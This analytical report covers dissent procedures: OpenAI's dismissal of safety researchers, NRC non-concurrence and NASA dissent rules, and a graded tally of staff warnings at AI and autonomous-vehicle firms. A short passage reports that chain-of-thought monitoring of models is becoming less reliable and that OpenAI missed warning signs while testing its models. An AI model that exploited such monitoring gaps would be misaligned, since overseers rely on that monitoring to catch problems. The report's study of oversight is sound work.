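OpenAI has good reason to enforce confidentiality. Its model designs are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and it has faced threats from both inside and outside the company. Before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, Free Press Journal reports. If safety researchers could share secrets whenever they thought it would help, anyone who wanted to leak could claim a safety motive. Even an honest researcher might misjudge what a competitor could learn from a document.

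Enforcement also makes outside investigations easier to arrange. OpenAI let METR see internal records on terms that included redaction. Executives would be less willing to agree to this if employees could privately give investigators the same material. Joshua Achiam raised a similar worry about lost access when he objected to "A Right to Warn" in 2024.

This is a strong argument for having rules that bind everyone. It supports these dismissals only if the three broke the rules and OpenAI would have dismissed other employees for the same thing. The public doesn't know whether either is true. If Wang's account is complete, her case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation, because she reported within minutes that she had opened the wrong email, which is roughly what a security department would want. But her account may omit something. OpenAI spoke of a number of violations across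 the three cases, and it may have legal reasons for not describing them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised the same problem. Two such disputes in under three years make it more important for OpenAI to show that it treats executives, salespeople and safety researchers alike, though they do not prove that it uses confidentiality to get rid of critics. An independent reviewer could check this from a record of the company's confidentiality cases with the names removed.

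### The case that unclear rules silence people

Suppose an outside investigator asks an OpenAI researcher whether a model behaved strangely in an earlier test. The researcher knows the answer but isn't sure whether the agreement with the investigator covers that test. By answering, the researcher might lose a job and unvested shares, while staying silent risks almost nothing. An employee who knew exactly what the agreement allowed could share all of it, but one who is unsure is safer saying much less, so the investigator never learns that there was something to ask about.

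This effect would be worst among staff who talk to outsiders with the company's approval and under their own names. Anonymous sources already know they are breaking the rules, so clearer rules would make little difference to them. After the dismissals, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic still spoke to Mills for the November article on unreleased models, though it is impossible to tell how many of them worked at OpenAI. If the dismissals discouraged people from talking to METR but not to journalists, OpenAI would have made leaks more likely while trying to prevent them.

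The direct evidence that staff still at OpenAI are afraid comes mainly from Korbak and colleagues, who had just lost their jobs and wanted the company to change course. They were well placed to hear from former colleagues, but their letter quotes none of them. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence, particularly if it asked whether they had withheld anything from an outside evaluator since October. It would also help to know how many concerns staff raised internally before and after the dismissals, though a drop could mean that they had less to worry about rather than that they were afraid to speak.

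The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Strict rules are easier to justify when employees can look them up, and safety researchers can accept strict rules if they know what those rules allow. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, not to exempt them from confidentiality.

Their other recommendations were that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and preserve people's ability to monitor its models. Monitoring often relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The three warn that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already publicly described it as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The open disagreement is over what to do about it, and the three want frontier labs to hold off on developments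 that make monitoring harder for as long as safety depends on monitoring.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Claim | First public | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocate | December 2025 | OpenAI denies suppressing research; no list of unpublished studies is public | Unresolved |
| Advertising will lead OpenAI to break its own rules | February 2026 | A forecast without a date | Unresolved |
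| AI progress may outrun human control once AI automates research | July 2026 | A warning about a risk, without a probability or date | Unresolved |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor its newest models during tests | September 2026 | OpenAI's own report describes missed and neglected warning signs | Borne out |
| Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job | October 2026 | Korbak was METR's technical contact, and OpenAI has not denied it | Borne out |
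| OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety first | October 2026 | OpenAI denies it; the investigation's findings are not public | Unresolved |
| The dismissals have made safety staff afraid to speak | October 2026 | Mainly the researchers' own account | Unresolved |

Of the seven claims, only the one about monitoring both concerns how OpenAI tested its systems and can be judged true or false. It was also the most specific, and two people made it in writing to executives who could have acted on it before the break-in.

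The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which it named in November as one of four organisations that would assess its work from inside the company. Whether METR's staff will learn as much as they did in the summer depends partly on what OpenAI's employees now feel free to tell them.

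## Nuclear and space agencies that record dissent by rule

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring did so by email, and the public learned of it months later from a newspaper. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, an employee with a similar objection can file a form that managers must answer in writing. NASA lets staff appeal a decision up to the head of the agency, though neither agency gives dissenters a veto. NASA tightened its rules after two space shuttle disasters in which managers had overruled or turned away worried engineers.

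### Non-concurrence

Several people must concur with most NRC documents before a manager signs them. *Fission Stories #194*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors nuclear safety, describes a draft inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. Any of them could have refused to concur, and the agency would then have had to respond formally.

The employee writes the objection in the first part of a form, and the employee's immediate supervisor comments in the second. The managers responsible for the document then explain whether they will change it and why. Under the NRC's instructions, the form stays attached to the draft as it moves up the management chain, so the person who signs the document can read the objection first. But the agency's directive on non-concurrence, NRC (2020), allows managers to sign before the process has finished, so an objection does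 not always delay a decision. The agency decides afterwards whether to publish the form.

### The differing professional opinion

Once the NRC has settled its position, an employee who still disagrees can file a differing professional opinion. The employee must identify the position, explain what is wrong with it, propose an alternative and describe what might happen if the agency does nothing. Contractors can also file one, though they cannot appeal. The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to stay unnamed.

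The NRC (2023) directive sets out who handles each step and how long it should take:

| Step | Who is responsible | Target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | The programme manager, the employee and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The programme manager, with the director of enforcement, the decision-maker and the employee | 10 |
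| Investigation and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | Usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 |
| Appeal | Usually the executive director for operations, who runs the NRC's staff | 77 |

Without an appeal, that comes to 135 business days, or a little over six months. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days.

The panel normally has three members, one chosen from a list that the employee supplies. Its chair usually comes from a different office, and as far as possible, no member should have helped form the disputed position. This makes the review fairly independent for an internal procedure, but the panel can only advise, and the head of the office that the employee is criticising usually makes the decision. The employee can appeal to the executive director, who is further removed from the dispute but does not have to appoint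 a new panel.

Management can also choose most of the panel that reviews an employee's objection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes how Troy Pruett, an NRC veteran, objected to letting a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days with an emergency diesel generator out of action. The panel had one member from Pruett's list and three chosen by management. It reported that it did not unanimously support the approval, so the procedure did at least record the split.

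While a case is open, the NRC shares the documents only with people who need them. When the case closes, the agency asks whether the employee wants the file published, with or without a name. Managers then decide what to release, aiming to review the file within ten business days. If the agency publishes the file and is seeking public comment on a related document, it must mention the dissent in its official notice. Staff must also attach the file to any related document they send to the commissioners, the presidential appointees who head the agency, so a rejected objection can still reach them when they make a later decision.

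### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

For five years, Michael Peck was the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told the NRC about a newly discovered fault, the Shoreline, about 600 metres from the reactors. In 2011 it reported that the Shoreline and two other local faults could shake the plant harder than the earthquake used to design much of its important equipment.

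The dispute was about which earthquake requirement Diablo Canyon had to meet. The plant's original design required all safety equipment to keep working at 0.4g, or 0.4 times the acceleration due to gravity. After geologists discovered the larger Hosgri fault in the 1970s, PG&E also assessed the plant at 0.75g and modified it so that enough equipment would survive to shut down the reactors and cool the fuel. The NRC concluded that shaking from the Shoreline fault would be no worse than the Hosgri earthquake. Peck thought PG&E had to meet the original requirement, which was stricter because it covered all the safety equipment. They could both be right about the shaking, because an earthquake can exceed 0.4g without reaching 0.75g.

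Peck used the non-concurrence process in 2012, without success. On 19 July 2013, by then an instructor at the agency's training centre, he filed the 42-page *Differing Professional Opinion* (2013), in which he argued that the NRC's response to the new findings was inconsistent with its own regulations and the plant's licence. He wanted the agency to shut the reactors until PG&E showed that the equipment could withstand the extra stress, or to approve exemptions. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains* reports that he had noted no immediate or significant safety issue, but thought that running a plant outside its design limits reduced its safety margins.

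The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, a release of internal records from 2015, shows how the agency handled Peck's dissenting opinion. The programme manager accepted it on 31 July and sent it to the head of the reactor office, whose position Peck was disputing. The target for handling such opinions was then 120 calendar days. Four weeks after it was accepted, Peck wrote that he had begun to think the opinion "had been lost in the system".

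Peck also objected to a proposed panel member from the same division as a colleague who, he said, was largely responsible for the NRC's position on the plant. He said she had also made allegations about him to the agency's inspector general, who cleared him. The NRC appointed someone else from that division, which Peck was prepared to accept if the colleague had no influence on the review. The agency had few earthquake specialists to choose from, and many of them had probably worked together.

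The panel and the reactor office took 302 days to review Peck's opinion. The executive director approved four extensions, for reasons that included annual leave, a government shutdown, an illness and waiting for information from PG&E. The office rejected the opinion on 29 May 2014, and Peck appealed on 23 June.

The public learned of the opinion on 25 August, when the Associated Press published Blood's *Expert calls for nuke plant closure* (2014). Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that wanted the plant closed, had also obtained the document and posted it online. But at least some of Peck's criticism was already public, since the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* mentions a report on his findings that the group had issued in November 2013.

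The NRC had rejected the opinion three months before Blood reported that it had not yet ruled, and it was now considering the appeal. The agency looked slower than it was because it had kept the first decision confidential, and a spokeswoman declined to comment. Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the committee that oversees the NRC, was alarmed that the report had apparently lingered for a year, and announced hearings. The agency corrected the record on 5 September in a letter to a local newspaper.

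Internal emails that the NRC later released show staff hurrying to prepare the file for publication. They normally waited until a case had closed and asked the employee first, but on 26 August they began checking the documents early. The executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal on 9 September, and Peck asked for publication. The agency released the file the next morning. It ran to 164 pages, according to the NRC's index. The appeal had taken 77 days, within the target of 80, so the leak probably sped up publication more than it sped up the decision.

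PG&E published its own earthquake study on the same day. Friends of the Earth suspected that PG&E and its regulator, the NRC, had coordinated the announcements. The NRC said it knew of no collaboration, and its staff referred the matter to the inspector general.

Days after he lost, Peck acknowledged in his *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. PG&E's own study confirms his claim that earthquakes on the three faults could exceed the original design level. It remains unresolved whether the plant was breaching its licence, because the agency that ruled against him was the one he accused of misapplying its rules. Outsiders can read both sides of that argument in the published file, which they cannot do for any of the recent disputes at OpenAI.

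### How often staff dissent, and what happens to them

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The number could be low because colleagues settle most disagreements informally, as the agency encourages, or because employees think filing is pointless or risky.

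It is harder to say how many dissents succeed. If a manager agrees with an employee early on, the employee can withdraw the opinion, and the NRC then keeps the file internal. Published cases may therefore underrepresent employees who persuaded their managers. A dissent that would be counted as a loss can also lead to changes. In 2006 three employees challenged the agency's approach to licensing nuclear fuel plants. The executive director rejected their appeal in January 2008, 14 months after they filed it, but ordered staff to clarify the licensing guidance and review how the agency checked that new plants were ready to operate.

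The NRC forbids retaliation and tells managers not to mark employees down for dissenting, though in 2018 it commissioned a study of reprisals and the fear of them. The inspector general can report how many employees allege reprisals and how many allegations investigators substantiate. With about ten cases a year, even a few allegations would be worrying, but a year without any would not show that staff felt safe, because neither figure would include people too frightened to file an opinion.

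Melanie Galloway, one of the three employees from 2006, later appears in the Peck emails among the senior staff whom the programme manager kept informed. So dissent need not end a career at the agency, but her case is weak evidence of what happens to most dissenters.

### The NRC's new deadlines

Congress passed a law in 2024, the ADVANCE Act, that told the NRC to make the effect of a dissent on its schedules proportionate to the safety issue at stake. How to improve both procedures was also one of the topics at a June 2025 workshop whose participants included former commissioners, managers and staff, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The agency changed its procedures on 6 March 2026:

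| Procedure | Earlier time or target (business days) | New target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 | 11 to 21 |

Staff now rank each dissent by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. People assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it. King told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

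Some of the time in Peck's case was clearly wasted, since several delays came from holidays and other commitments. A dissenter with a concern about an operating reactor has good reason to want a quick answer. But the panel also needed information from PG&E and had other experts review it, which would be difficult in 21 business days. The NRC's evidence that the new targets are realistic comes from two trials, which averaged 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so neither tested a full panel review.

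The ranking also matters more than it used to. An opinion like Peck's, which raised a possible licence breach but no immediate danger, might receive a low rank before a panel had examined whether the breach was real. The NRC could reduce that risk by publishing the rank and the reasons for it with each file.

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had lost a net 500 or so staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. The NRC is also rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. In a letter on 18 September, two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about those changes, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could request such specific records because the agency has to keep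 them.

### Challenger and Columbia

Two accidents strongly influenced NASA's rules on dissent. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The coldest previous launch had been at that temperature, and afterward they had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Cold stiffens rubber, so it closes gaps more slowly. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew.

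NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's executives asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch over its engineers' objections. The next morning, it was 36°F at the pad. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

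The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the Challenger disaster, found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had first advised against launching. The NASA managers who received that advice disagreed with it and did not pass it on to those officials. A rule requiring them to do so would have given the senior officials a chance to stop the launch.

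In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers could not tell from video of the impact how badly it had damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later identified three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. One manager had begun arranging for the pictures, but the head of the mission management team stopped the effort after failing to find anyone with a formal requirement for them.

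Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who had made one of the requests, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The investigators noted that managers had expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether it was. The board also concluded that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if it had recognised the damage early enough. Rocha's warning would have been worth sending even though he could not yet show that there was a hole in the wing.

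### NASA's formal dissent process

The Columbia board recommended an engineering authority that the shuttle programme neither funded nor directed. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. Their staff work alongside project teams but can take a disagreement up their own chain of command. A project manager responsible for the budget and launch date therefore cannot decide alone that a risk to the crew is acceptable.

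Under NASA's project rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The next level of management then decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, who runs NASA. The final decision goes into the project's records. The process is meant for decisions that are still open, whereas an NRC employee files a differing professional opinion after the agency has taken a position.

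One of the most prominent tests of these arrangements came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July, though one safe flight does not show that they had overestimated the risk. This time, both the administrator and the public knew about the objections before the launch.

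Published figures on NASA's formal dissents are hard to find. A 2004 survey for the agency found that staff still did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter of dissent against budget cuts and changes that they feared would weaken safety. Many withheld their names, which suggests that a right to dissent had not removed their fear of retaliation.

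### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters failed during the approach. Boeing maintained that it could safely bring the crew home, but some NASA engineers doubted that anyone understood the thruster failures well enough to be sure.

NASA acknowledged the disagreement publicly in early August, while it was still deciding. On 24 August it announced that Starliner would return empty, a decision supported by all the NASA organisations at the final review. The capsule landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Unlike the warnings about Challenger and Columbia, the engineers' doubts affected the decision in time.

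The investigation report that NASA released in February 2026 was much more critical. NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Some staff told investigators that managers had dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted, and that people had shouted in meetings about the crew's return. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, found the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware faults. NASA reached a cautious decision despite treating some dissenters badly, but a formal right of appeal does little for staff who have already stopped speaking up.

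### What public agencies have to disclose

NASA and the NRC are federal agencies, so the Freedom of Information Act covers their files. The NRC refused to release Peck's opinion while his appeal was open, but Friends of the Earth later used the Act to obtain the emails about the panel, the missed deadlines and the rush to publish. Outsiders could then judge how the agency had treated Peck's objection, as well as whether the agency had the better technical argument.

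Congress can also demand documents, call officials to testify and change the procedures by law. Private AI companies have no general duty to release internal records to the public. A lab that copied the NRC's forms and panels could still keep the resulting files private unless it also accepted an obligation to publish them.

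## How often the dissenters were right

The NRC can count the formal dissents its staff file, including those that managers reject. AI companies publish no such record, so a tally of their dissenters has to start with the warnings that became public. The cases from Tesla to Anthropic contain 34 specific claims in which staff or contractors disputed what their company was saying or doing about a system's abilities, timetable or safety, including how carefully it tested the system.

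That rule leaves out claims about contracts, the law and why companies dismissed people. It also leaves out staff who described a system's limits without disputing the company's position, such as the Tesla engineers who testified about Autopilot and the Cruise assessors who found that the cars had trouble recognising children. Devin Kim's warnings about Grok are left out because no public document yet shows when he made them.

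### The graded claims

The delay runs from when someone first raised the claim inside the company or, if that date is unknown, from the event the claim describes.

| Claim | Kind | Date | Route | Delay | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's cars were at Level 2 | Capability | March 2021 | Records request | 58 days | Borne out |
| Tesla's robotaxis relied on detailed local mapping | Capability | October 2024 | Leak | 19 months | Unresolved |
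| Cruise's cars regularly stalled in traffic | Capability | May 2022 | Letter to regulator, then press | 2 months | Borne out |
| Simulated annealing reliably beats Google's AlphaChip | Capability | October 2020 | Leak | About 18 months | Partly borne out |
| RePlAce gives shorter wiring than AlphaChip with far less computing | Capability | By March 2022 | Leak | Unknown | Partly borne out |
| Commercial tools are competitive with AlphaChip | Capability | Summer 2020 | Court filing | About 30 months | Borne out |
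| AlphaChip's results are not "superhuman" | Capability | By March 2022 | Leak, court filing | Unknown | Partly borne out |
| Google compared AlphaChip unfairly with commercial tools | Capability | June 2021 | Court filing | 20 months | Unresolved |
| Apple's new Siri features worked two-thirds to 80% of the time | Capability | March 2025 | Leak | Days | Unresolved |
| Siri staff had never seen some of the demonstrated features working | Capability | June 2024 | Leak | 10 months | Unresolved |
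| People, not AI, completed most of Nate's orders | Capability | 2021 | Leak | Under 18 months | Borne out |
| Musk's self-driving promise for 2021 did not match the engineering | Date | March 2021 | Records request | 58 days | Borne out |
| Expanding Tesla's robotaxis safely could take years | Date | May 2026 | Leak | None known | Unresolved |
| Self-driving cars will take a decade to spread widely in major cities | Date | 2018 | Leak | None known | Unresolved |
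| Higher automation requires one or two million miles per intervention | Safety | March 2021 | Records request | 58 days | Unresolved |
| Tesla's hardware and software were not ready | Safety | 2023 | Interview | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Full Self-Driving is not ten times safer than a human driver | Safety | May 2026 | Leak | Unknown | Borne out |
| Uber damaged a car nearly every other day in February | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Unresolved |
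| Uber had not properly vetted or trained some operators | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Partly borne out |
| Uber rarely dismissed operators who kept breaking rules | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Unresolved |
| Each Uber car needed more than one person | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Borne out |
| Uber's technology was causing accidents | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Partly borne out |
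| Uber needed a culture rooted in safety | Safety | March 2018 | Leak | Nearly 9 months | Borne out |
| Cruise left a safety report unprocessed for six months | Safety | May 2022 | Letter to regulator, then press | 2 months | Unresolved |
| Cruise's safety staff could not see collision data | Safety | May 2022 | Letter to regulator, then press | 2 months | Unresolved |
| Cruise's employees generally thought the launch premature | Safety | May 2022 | Letter to regulator, then press | 2 months | Unresolved |
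| Cruise's cars needed to detect people underneath them better | Safety | October 2023 | Report that a regulator's judge ordered | Under 4 months | Borne out |
| OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies | Safety | 2023 | Interview | Under 18 months | Unresolved |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety review | Safety | November 2022 | Interview | 19 months | Borne out |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | Safety | May 2024 | Leak | 2 months | Borne out |
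| Altman lied to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | Safety | 2023 | Leak | About 16 months | Partly borne out |
| The safety board approved only one of three GPT-4 enhancements | Safety | Winter 2022 | Leak | Over 2 years | Unresolved |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor its newest models during tests | Safety | Before July 2026 | Leak | Months | Borne out |
| Unless AI development slows soon, there is a strong chance it ends humanity | Safety | September 2026 | Interview | None known | Unresolved |

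The totals are:

| Kind of claim | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Promised dates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 12 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 34 |

The evidence at least partly supports seven of the 11 claims about present capability, compared with ten of the 20 about safety and one of the three about dates. But four of those seven came from Satrajit Chatterjee's team at Google and concerned a single piece of software. Without the Google dispute, capability falls to three out of six, the same proportion as safety. Including the Tesla witnesses and Cruise assessors, however, would add three more capability claims that were borne out. Capability claims ought to do well anyway, because they are the easiest to check.

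Most of the safety claims that proved correct were about procedure. Staff were right that a company had skipped a review, rushed a test, removed the second person from a car or failed to monitor its models properly. None of these staff predicted a particular accident. Managers can act on such claims without agreeing on how likely an accident is, because putting a second person back in the car costs roughly the same whatever the risk.

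Three claims about dates are too few for any comparison, and their grades depend heavily on wording. CJ Moore doubted Musk's promise for 2021, so nothing Tesla has done since can change that grade. A prediction that Tesla would never run cars without supervision would now look wrong, but the same prediction about customers' cars would not yet have been disproved. Even Tesla's 2027 target for customers' cars applies only inside its robotaxi zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

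### Why the count is not a rate

None of the 34 claims was graded "not borne out", but engineers are wrong more often than that. They misread data, generalise from one bad week or underestimate how fast their colleagues will fix something, and thousands of engineers at these companies must have raised concerns that came to nothing. Those concerns are still in the companies' files because nobody had a reason to make them public.

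Correct warnings are much more likely than mistaken ones to become public. Federal investigators examined Uber's testing programme because one of its cars had killed someone. Lawyers who obtain a company's emails quote the ones that help their client, and a journalist has a better story if the engineer was right.

Suppose staff at several companies give 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right. Half of the right warnings become public, through accidents, lawsuits or the press, but only one in 20 of the wrong ones does.

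| | Warnings given | Warnings the public hears of |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 |

An outsider who checked all 95 known warnings would find that 50 were right, or 53%. The true rate is 10%. More generally, if *p* is the true share of right warnings, *a* the chance that a right one surfaces and *b* the chance that a wrong one does:

share right among known warnings = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

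In the example, *a* is ten times *b*, so a true rate of 50% would look like 91%. Calculating the true rate from the known warnings requires knowing *a* and *b*, and nobody knows either for AI companies.

Public cases can also understate how often dissenters are right, because managers who agree with a warning may settle the matter quietly, as at the NRC. If only one in 50 of the correct warnings became public, people would hear of two correct ones and 45 wrong ones, and the dissenters would seem to be right 4% of the time. This probably happens often with small faults. It is less likely with the warnings in the table, most of which became news because the company acted on them slowly or not at all.

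Another problem with the table is that 16 of its 34 claims are unresolved. The share that are at least partly right could be anywhere from 53% (18 of 34), if all the unresolved claims are wrong, to 100%, if they are all right. The claims are also not independent, since 11 of them come from Robbie Miller's email and Chatterjee's team.

Hindsight also affects the grading. The press knew about the crash when it chose which parts of Miller's email to quote, and anyone who now divides those passages into claims knows about it too. This is less of a problem for Moore's claims because an official wrote them down more than nine months before the end of the year they concerned.

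A low share of correct warnings would not be a good reason to ignore dissenters. In the invented example, a company that dismissed all 1,000 warnings because nine in ten were wrong would miss 100 real problems. Whether it is worth checking them all depends on how much time and money each check takes and how bad the problems are. It would usually be worthwhile at a company whose product can kill people.

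### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Wrong or doubtful warnings sometimes become famous. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, went public with his belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. He had first presented his evidence inside the company, where a vice president and the head of responsible innovation rejected it. Google told him there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)", Fortune (2022) reported, and put him on leave. The company accused him of violating its privacy policy, according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*.

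Few dissenters have had less support from their peers than Lemoine. The New York Times reported that hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion. Fortune found that the AI researchers who argued about the case on Twitter all agreed that LaMDA was not sentient, and disagreed only about who was to blame for Lemoine's mistake.

His claim is nevertheless unresolved under the rule used for every other claim here, because nobody can name evidence that would settle it. Researchers would normally check a test for consciousness against known cases, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI. Theories of consciousness also disagree about what to look for, so a system could be conscious under one theory and not under another, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026). Some theories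 hold that only living organisms can be conscious, which would rule out LaMDA whatever it said. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an attempt to weigh the evidence under many theories at once, concludes that the evidence against consciousness in large language models is "not decisive".

An unresolved claim can still be very unlikely. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024, two years after Lemoine spoke. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that any AI system then had subjective experience was 1%, and the mean was 12% because a minority gave much higher figures. Their median estimate of the chance that anyone would be able to tell whether a system had it was 60%. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, but it can't settle whether LaMDA had feelings. Grading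 dissenters by expert opinion would also make their grades depend on how many colleagues agreed with them, when dissenters are usually people whose colleagues or managers disagree with them.

Some of Lemoine's claims are easier to assess. He reported that LaMDA talked about its rights and personhood, and the roughly 20 pages of conversation he published show it discussing its own sentience, which supports his description of its behaviour. He was also more careful in his internal report than in public. "We can't answer that question definitively at this point," he wrote of LaMDA's sentience. The research published in 2026 supports that statement, but this is a much weaker claim than the one that made him famous, and Google could have accepted it without changing anything.

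### What research on internal reports adds

Studies of corporate fraud have the same selection problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles about each to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

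These figures show that employees matter, but they do not measure how often employees are right. Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept only those against large American companies, and removed most that looked frivolous, including suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. An employee who made a false accusation would therefore rarely appear in the sample. The researchers also dropped cases in which executives had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known it would fail. That made sense in a study of fraud, but it excludes the kind of dispute engineers and executives have about launch dates.

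Among the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That is a strong reason for employees to keep quiet, whether their case is weak or good. Silence from those with weak cases would make public warnings more accurate than private ones.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud came to light at former clients of Arthur Andersen and at other companies. After the audit firm collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under extra scrutiny whether or not anyone suspected them in particular. The estimate corresponds roughly to *a* in the formula above, the chance that a real problem surfaces. No comparable event has opened the internal records of several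 AI companies to scrutiny at once.

Company hotline records, unlike the fraud studies, include reports that turned out to be wrong. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest seller of hotline systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. Stubben and Welch also summarised an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that version, companies that used their systems one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

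Stubben and Welch's explanation is that the reports let managers deal with problems early. That is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. The finding is also weak evidence that the reports were accurate, because a hotline could be worth having even if most reports were mistaken.

The most direct figures are substantiation rates, the share of reports that a company investigates and decides are true:

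| Compiled by | Reports covered | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, from its customers' data | 2.37 million in 2025, at 4,052 organisations | 44% (median organisation) |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), from companies' own answers | 8,095 in the year to June 2025, at 134 companies | 24% (average, of those within the whistleblowing law's scope) |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) counts a report as substantiated if it is even partly correct, and leaves out cases with too little information to decide. NAVEX also sells the hotlines, and a high substantiation rate makes them look useful. ASIC (2025), the Australian companies regulator, has no such interest, but it relied on what companies told it.

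Both sets of figures depend on who investigates and how. The Australian companies that averaged less than three weeks per investigation substantiated 15% of reports, while slower ones substantiated between 26% and 33%. The rate was 39% where the legal department investigated and 26% where human resources did. These comparisons involve only a few dozen companies, and different departments may receive different kinds of report, but some of the variation probably reflects how thoroughly the companies investigated.

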